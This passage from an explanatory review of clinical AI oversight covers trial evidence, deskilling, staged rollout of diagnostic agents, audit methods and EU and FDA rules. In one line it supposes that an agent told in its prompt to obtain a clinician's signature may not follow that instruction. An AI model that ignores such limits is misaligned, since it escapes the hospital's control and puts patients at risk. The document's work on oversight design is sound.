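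Counting positive studies is less informative than pooling effects. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025 and found that 121 (86%) reported positive results. Strong and colleagues caution against reading this figure as an estimate of effectiveness. The count includes studies that measured only speed or whether staff liked a tool, and many of the studies took place in controlled settings.

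The review also shows that evidence on institutions is limited. Of the 140 studies, 88 examined diagnostic interpretation, such as reading scans, and only 11 were designed to examine implementation, meaning how an institution puts a tool into use. Four of the 26 studies of treatment decisions measured patient outcomes. Strong and colleagues identify training, a good fit with existing work and visible leadership as recurring conditions for success. They also point out that better detection may not help patients if staffing, procedures for urgent cases and access to treatment stay the same. These explanations are sensible and agree with Penda's experience, but far fewer studies support them than support the claim that AI can help someone read a scan.

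### Do trials of older models still count?

Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies. The Nairobi trial used GPT-4o, the Kano study used o1-mini, and the best-known vignette trial used GPT-4. Better models might well produce better results. The Nairobi paper describes its findings as a benchmark for one point in time rather than a fixed estimate of what LLMs can do.

Differences between AI models may explain some of the variation in results. Physicians gained about 2 points from GPT-4 in 2023, whereas participants in the kidney disease trial by Bentegeac and colleagues gained about 20 from GPT-5. The trials' cases and designs also differed, so the model is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

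A better model improves some steps in the process more than others. If the AI in the invented clinic flagged every error instead of 60% of them, and clinicians still acted on half of the flags, errors would fall by 50%. With the old model, errors would fall by almost as much (48%) if clinicians acted on 80% of the flags. Even with perfect flagging, only 3 patients in 1,000 would benefit, unless the new model were also better at finding the errors that matter most.

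In Nairobi, the panel judged most of the advice in red alerts safe and appropriate, so a newer model could not have made that advice much safer. It might have helped more by catching errors that the tool passed with a green check mark.

Clinicians may also respond differently to a better model. Fewer false alarms could make them more willing to act on the true ones. But if the model is nearly always right, they may stop checking it, and those who do check will find it harder to improve on its answers.

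Two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues allow a rough comparison of older and generative AI. In the 2024 analysis, which mostly covered older kinds of AI, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone by 0.23. In the later analysis, which covered generative AI, the gain was 0.53 and the shortfall was 0.35. Generative AI has therefore not clearly made people better at combining their own judgment with a machine's. The comparison is limited because the tasks differ between the two analyses. Peer-reviewed papers also often appear long after the experiments, so even the later analysis provides little evidence about the newest models.

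Results on a model's accuracy go out of date first. Results on whether staff read and act on alerts should last longer, because a new model doesn't change how busy a clinic is or whether a manager follows up.

Comparison groups are changing too. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues used generative AI much more often than those in the 2024 ChatGPT trial, and nearly all the students in the rheumatology trial had used an LLM before. A new trial that lets its comparison group use its normal resources may be comparing a hospital's AI tool with the chatbots clinicians already have on their phones. It could find a small difference even if both are much better than no AI.

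## What oversight by clinicians should look like

Hospitals have little influence over the quality of the next model, but they decide how their clinicians check its work. Outside breast screening, researchers have rarely compared different ways of overseeing the same AI in live care. The case for each design choice below therefore combines evidence from several settings with some reasoning that has not been tested directly.

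### Review before a step that cannot be undone

Clinicians should review an agent's work just before steps that are hard to reverse, such as injecting a drug or letting a patient read that they may have lymphoma. A wrong line in a draft note is easier to correct. Some steps become hard to reverse earlier than they appear to. In Nairobi, officers who had already explained a plan to the patient felt awkward about changing it.

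Oversight doesn't require a clinician to approve everything an agent does. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper, accept that an agent's outputs may not all need review if strict risk thresholds trigger mandatory human intervention. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, add that agents need limited permissions and a way to recover from errors. For example, the hospital's record system should reject any drug order without a clinician's signature. Telling the agent in its prompt to get a signature is weaker protection, because the agent may not follow the instruction.

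A single late checkpoint also has drawbacks, because an early mistake may already have affected later steps and the reviewer cannot easily fill gaps in the patient's history. Emergencies cannot wait in a review queue, so they need a separate route to a person who is available immediately.

### Spending attention where the errors are

Suppose an AI system produces 200 drafts a day, 10 of which contain a serious error, and one clinician has two hours to check them. The clinician can either skim every draft or read a fifth of them carefully. Suppose also that skimming catches 30% of the errors, while careful reading catches 80% of the errors in the drafts that are read.

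| How the clinician spends two hours | Serious errors in the drafts read | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds on each of 200 drafts | 10 | 3 |
| 3 minutes on each of 40 drafts, chosen by a good risk score | 8 | 6.4 |
| 3 minutes on each of 40 drafts, chosen by a useless risk score | 2 | 1.6 |

Reading a fifth of the drafts carefully is better only if the risk score places about four of the ten errors in that fifth. The score in the MASAI breast screening trial would easily meet that threshold, but AMIE's stated confidence in Boston probably would not. A hospital that reviews by risk should also check a random sample of the low-risk drafts, because otherwise it won't find out which errors the score misses.

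### Whether the clinician commits to a view first

A clinician who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer has at least thought about the case independently. In MASAI, radiologists looked at each scan before they saw the AI's marks. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this order may preserve clinicians' ability to reason for themselves. The concern is that a fluent AI narrative frames the case before the doctor has begun to think about it, so the doctor edits an explanation instead of building one. The paper presents this as a hypothesis. If it is right, doctors who read the AI's account first should come up with fewer ideas of their own, miss more planted errors and do worse when the AI is taken away.

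The experiments so far don't show that clinicians diagnose more accurately when they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's analysis. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did better on final diagnoses and next steps. In the kidney disease trial, participants committed first but left 93 answers wrong after seeing a correct suggestion, and they may have put less effort into their first answers.

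Having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's advice also leaves a record of what they thought before and after it. A hospital can use this record to count how many errors the AI corrected and how many it caused. Committing first is probably worth the extra time for trainees, for diagnoses that are dangerous to miss and for a random sample of other cases.

### What the reviewer sees

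Omissions are the hardest errors to notice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that software alert clinicians to missing, corrupted or unexpected data, in guidance transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). It also warns against information overload. For the 67-year-old man with a cough, a useful screen might show the suggested diagnosis of pneumonia with a note that nobody has asked about leg swelling.

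Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue that clinicians need to know where a recommendation came from, what evidence supports it and what the system was not designed to do, but don't need access to the model's internal parameters. This is sensible, but more explanation doesn't always lead to better checking. In one experiment, physicians were more likely to accept both right and wrong answers when the answers came with a supporting source. A hospital should therefore test its own screen on cases with known errors before assuming an added explanation helps.

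### Who has the time, and who can stop the system

*Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 physicians and nurses in Germany, who expected agents to reduce routine administration but add monitoring, checking and the handling of exceptions. The study recorded volunteers' expectations and did not measure workload. Simple arithmetic supports the expectation of more checking, though. Reviewing sixty drafts at two minutes each takes two hours, and clinicians will skim if the rota doesn't include that time. Hospitals should subtract review time when they calculate how much time an agent saves.

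Anyone treating a patient should be able to overrule an AI system for that patient, and a named person should be able to pause it across the hospital at any hour. Joyce and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds for a pause in advance and preparing a substitute workflow. They also want the team that oversees a tool to share as few members as possible with the team that deploys it, which makes sense because people who championed a tool may be slow to turn it off.

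Stopping an agent can leave a task unfinished. For example, an agent halted while changing a patient's medication may have canceled the old drug without ordering the new one. The hospital needs a list of unfinished actions and someone to complete them.

### Whether staff can still work without it

A substitute workflow is useful only if clinicians can still do the job unaided. The most discussed evidence that they may lose this ability comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during the examination. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

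Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for factors such as patients' age and sex.

There are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains all of this:

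- The study had no comparison centers that went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed could have contributed.
- The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before to 1,382 after, counting those done with AI. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully.
- Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which is below the earlier rate without it. Fading skill could produce this pattern, but so could more hurried examinations or patients with fewer adenomas.
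- The interval matches a calculation that treats every colonoscopy as independent. A design effect of about 1.8 for clustering by doctor would widen it enough to include zero.

Three months is also a short time for doctors to lose a skill they built over thousands of procedures. They may have paid less attention when the AI was off, which would still matter to their patients but might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A stronger study would introduce AI at different centers in a random order and follow each doctor's unaided results.

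Xu, Zhang and colleagues describe the wider evidence on loss of skill as early-stage, much of it from simulations and surveys taken at a single point in time. They distinguish experienced doctors who lose a skill from trainees who never acquire it, and propose protected exercises without AI. Nobody has shown that such exercises work, but they are cheap and would give a hospital a regular measure of how well its staff perform without AI.

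### Measuring whether oversight works

Safety reports alone will miss many failures. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients often don't know an AI tool was involved in their care, so they cannot report it. Duke's hospitals have added an AI flag to their ordinary incident form, and a clinician who specializes in AI helps review each flagged event. Hospitals can use such flags to learn about errors that somebody noticed, but they need other methods to find the rest.

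One way to measure how well reviewers catch errors is to plant some. Staff insert drafts with known mistakes into the review queue, count how many the reviewers catch, and remove the rest before they can affect anyone. With 100 planted errors and a catch rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. The system's own past mistakes are the best material, since invented errors may be too easy to catch. Reviewers should know that the program exists, but this may make them more alert than usual, so the measured catch rate is probably higher than their usual rate.

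Hospitals can also learn from real cases by splitting the override rate according to whether the AI was right. Suppose clinicians accept 800 of 1,000 suggestions and override 200. Auditors check a random 100 from each group, find that 5 of the accepted suggestions were wrong, and find that 60 of the overridden ones were wrong. Scaled up to all 1,000 suggestions, the results are:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
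|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 760 | 40 |
| Overridden | 80 | 120 |

Clinicians rejected 120 of the 160 wrong suggestions (75%) and 80 of the 840 right ones (9.5%). If they found the correct answer whenever they overrode a wrong suggestion, their review raised accuracy from 84% to 88%. An audit of overrides alone would have missed the 40 wrong suggestions that clinicians accepted.

The least certain figure is the 5 errors found in 100 accepted suggestions. With a sample that small, the true number of accepted errors could be anywhere from about 13 to 90, and the catch rate from 57% to 90%. Checking 400 accepted suggestions and finding the same 5% would narrow the catch rate to between 66% and 83%. Auditors should therefore spend most of their effort on accepted advice rather than overrides. They should also sample cases in which the AI raised no concern, because in Nairobi one in three treatment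 plans with a green check mark contained an error.

Silent deployment before launch can measure an agent's accuracy on local patients and how many alerts staff would have to handle. Measuring accuracy takes longer when a condition is rare. If 2% of patients have sepsis, 1,000 patients include only 20 cases, and a sensitivity of 80% measured on those cases has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 250 cases, or 12,500 patients.

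Silent testing also raises an ethical problem. During the Nairobi rollout, a hidden version of the tool logged red alerts about a young adult who later died, and the officer could not see them. Before a silent period starts, the hospital should decide whether someone outside the care team will watch for the most dangerous outputs and when that person may alert the team. This monitoring makes the test slightly less clean, but that seems acceptable.

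### A staged plan for one hospital

In this example, a hospital wants an agent to read clinicians' notes, suggest diagnoses and draft orders in its urgent care clinic. Before starting, the hospital records how often errors occur without the agent, names the people responsible and writes down how the clinic will run if the agent is off. It then gives the agent more freedom in stages. The thresholds below are illustrations, and each hospital should set its own based on how much harm an error could do.

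| Stage | What the agent may do | Move on if | Stop or step back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Silent | Writes drafts that the care team does not see | Auditors find no dangerous error in 300 cases, and staff could handle the volume | Dangerous errors appear, or accuracy is much worse for one group of patients |
| 2. Full approval | Shows drafts to a random half of clinicians, who approve or reject each one | Reviewers catch at least 80 of 100 planted serious errors, and audited care is better than in the other half | Reviewers catch fewer than 60, or an error they had no time to check harms a patient |
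| 3. Review by risk | Has low-risk drafts checked by sample; a clinician still approves all drugs and urgent cases | A random sample of 1,000 low-risk drafts contains no dangerous error | A dangerous error appears in the sample, or the catch rate falls |
| 4. Acting alone on a short list | Places orders that staff can cancel, such as a repeat blood test | Auditors find no serious error in 3,000 actions; the hospital may then add one more type | A serious error occurs, or staff can no longer run the clinic without the agent |

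By the rule of three, an agent that makes no dangerous errors in 300 cases is unlikely to have a true rate above about 1%. The limit falls to about 0.3% with 1,000 cases and 0.1% with 3,000. But a test that allows no errors is strict, even with only 300 cases. An agent with a true dangerous error rate of 0.5% would fail it 78% of the time. A hospital that considers 0.5% acceptable at this stage, because clinicians will check every draft at the next stage, should use a larger sample and allow a few errors.

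The second stage randomizes clinicians within the clinic, which avoids the imbalance between sites that complicated the Nairobi trial. It still won't show whether patients recover better, because one clinic sees too few of them. Hospitals could pool their results to find out. Joyce and colleagues describe a registry run by the American College of Radiology that already collects data from many organizations on some AI tools.

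After a model update, the agent should return to an earlier stage for a shorter test of the whole system, because replacing one component with a better one can make the whole system worse. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary on autonomous medical AI, cites an experiment in which researchers combined the best available agent for each part of a diagnostic task. The combination was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a system of weaker agents that worked together better.

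### Included Health's arrangement

Included Health, the virtual care company working with Google on a randomized trial, has published a governance model for a different assistant, which runs on GPT-4 and answers patients' health questions by chat. Before launch, staff listed the ways the assistant could fail and tried to provoke those failures. A classifier trained on 200 past conversations sorts each question as standard, high-risk or emergency. The assistant handles routine questions, and riskier situations go to people.

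From June to August 2025, Included Health gave the assistant to half of its patients. According to the company's paper, *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance*, physicians, nurses and a pharmacist reviewed every clinical conversation daily for seven weeks. They judged 96% of the replies accurate and found no unaddressed safety risk. The classifier sent 65% fewer standard questions straight to support staff. Patients' experience was about as good as in the comparison group (Included Health, 2026).

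The company calls this human-in-the-loop review, but clinicians read the replies after patients had received them, so it was human-on-the-loop. Daily review can prevent a repeat of an error, but it may be too late for a patient who should have gone to hospital that morning, whose main protection is the classifier.

The classifier sorted 80% of questions correctly. The company's summary doesn't separate the errors into harmless questions sent to staff unnecessarily and urgent ones treated as routine. It reports that the safeguard failed to trigger in 1.7% of high-risk cases, but that the assistant still directed those patients to appropriate care. The 200 training conversations may also include very few emergencies. If 1% were emergencies, the classifier would have learned from about two.

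Reviewing everything at first is a good way to find such problems, and few companies have published this much about how they did it. However, the results come from the company's own staff, and they concern answers to questions, so they are not evidence about an agent that diagnoses.

### What the rules require

In the European Union, the main text is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the system's risk, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". For medical AI, the article doesn't require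 a clinician to approve each output.

None of this binds medical AI yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private hospital could therefore use a tool bought in 2027 for years without Article 14 applying to it.

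The rules may change again before then. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that lawmakers rejected a proposal to remove medical devices from the Act's full scope. But a pending revision of EU device law could still make that law the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

In the United States, the FDA's January 2026 guidance explains which decision support software escapes regulation as a medical device. Such software must meet four criteria. It doesn't analyze medical images or signals such as a heart tracing; it works with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines; it supports a health professional's decision; and it lets that professional review the basis of each recommendation independently. The guidance is not binding, but applying its reasoning to the kinds of tools in this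 reference gives a fairly clear picture:

| Kind of tool | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a clinician's note in a non-urgent visit | May be exempt | The clinician can review the basis and decide |
| Sepsis alarm | Medical device | The decision is urgent, so there is little time to review |
| Agent that tells patients what may be wrong | Medical device | It advises patients, not only professionals |
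| Risk score for mammograms | Medical device | It analyzes images |

The FDA considers automation bias more likely in urgent decisions, when a clinician has no time to weigh other information, and this fits the evidence from hospital wards. Its exemption for other software is harder to reconcile with the evidence, because it depends on what the developer intends and explains, not on whether clinicians check the software's output. In its guidance, the FDA says only that some developers may need to run usability tests.

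US hospitals also have guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits them, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* reports that the guidance appeared on September 17, 2025 and has seven elements, including governance, quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety events. The guidance advises hospitals to test tools on local data and train staff for their roles, according to a summary in *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* adds that hospitals should name the people responsible for monitoring.

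The Joint Commission and CHAI describe this document as initial and high-level. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman explains that it assesses a hospital's governance, not individual AI products. A certified hospital could still have reviewers who miss most of the errors in a particular tool's drafts.

Neither Article 14 nor the FDA guidance sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats the definition of effective oversight as an unsolved problem. Regulators could measure oversight using planted errors and split override rates, but they would have to choose a threshold for each task.

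### Approval, blame and autonomy

Some people want a clinician to approve every output that could affect care. The clinician may know things missing from the record, and patients know who is responsible for the decision. *Beyond autonomy* makes a version of this argument for high-stakes diagnosis and treatment, where it describes autonomous AI as unsuitable. Approval is also the easiest arrangement to adopt, since it fits how doctors already supervise trainees.

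Critics reply that a signature can give the clinician the blame without any real control. Xu, Zhang and colleagues call this a responsibility paradox. The physician remains formally accountable for a decision shaped by software that the physician did not design and cannot fully inspect. The German clinicians expressed a similar concern, which Mache and colleagues summarize as delegating action without delegating responsibility. In the invented clinic with 200 drafts a day, a doctor who skims them all will miss and approve seven serious errors.

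This objection is strong, but it supports giving clinicians better conditions for review rather than removing them. Legal liability depends on the country, the type of system, the contracts and what each party did. A hospital can at least record how many cases it gave the reviewer, how much time it allowed and what the screen showed. Investigators could then tell whether the reviewer was careless or the task was impossible, and the hospital would have a reason not to assign such tasks.

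Others would let well-tested systems act alone on narrow tasks. Even *Beyond autonomy* accepts this for low-risk, high-volume work, and cites ChestLink, which reports some normal chest X-rays in Europe without a radiologist. According to the commentary, ChestLink has a sensitivity of 99.9% and reports 36.4% of normal X-rays by itself. At those rates, if 4,000 of 10,000 X-rays were abnormal, radiologists would have 2,188 fewer to read, but 4 of the X-rays they didn't see would be abnormal.

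Whether that is acceptable depends on what radiologists would have found in the same 2,188 X-rays. Radiologists miss abnormalities too, particularly when nearly every image is normal, and they could spend the time saved on harder cases. The argument for removing supervision is much weaker for an agent that interviews patients, because nobody has measured its error rate with real patients when it is unsupervised. Before a hospital hands over any task, it should decide who is responsible for errors, since no clinician will have signed off on the results.
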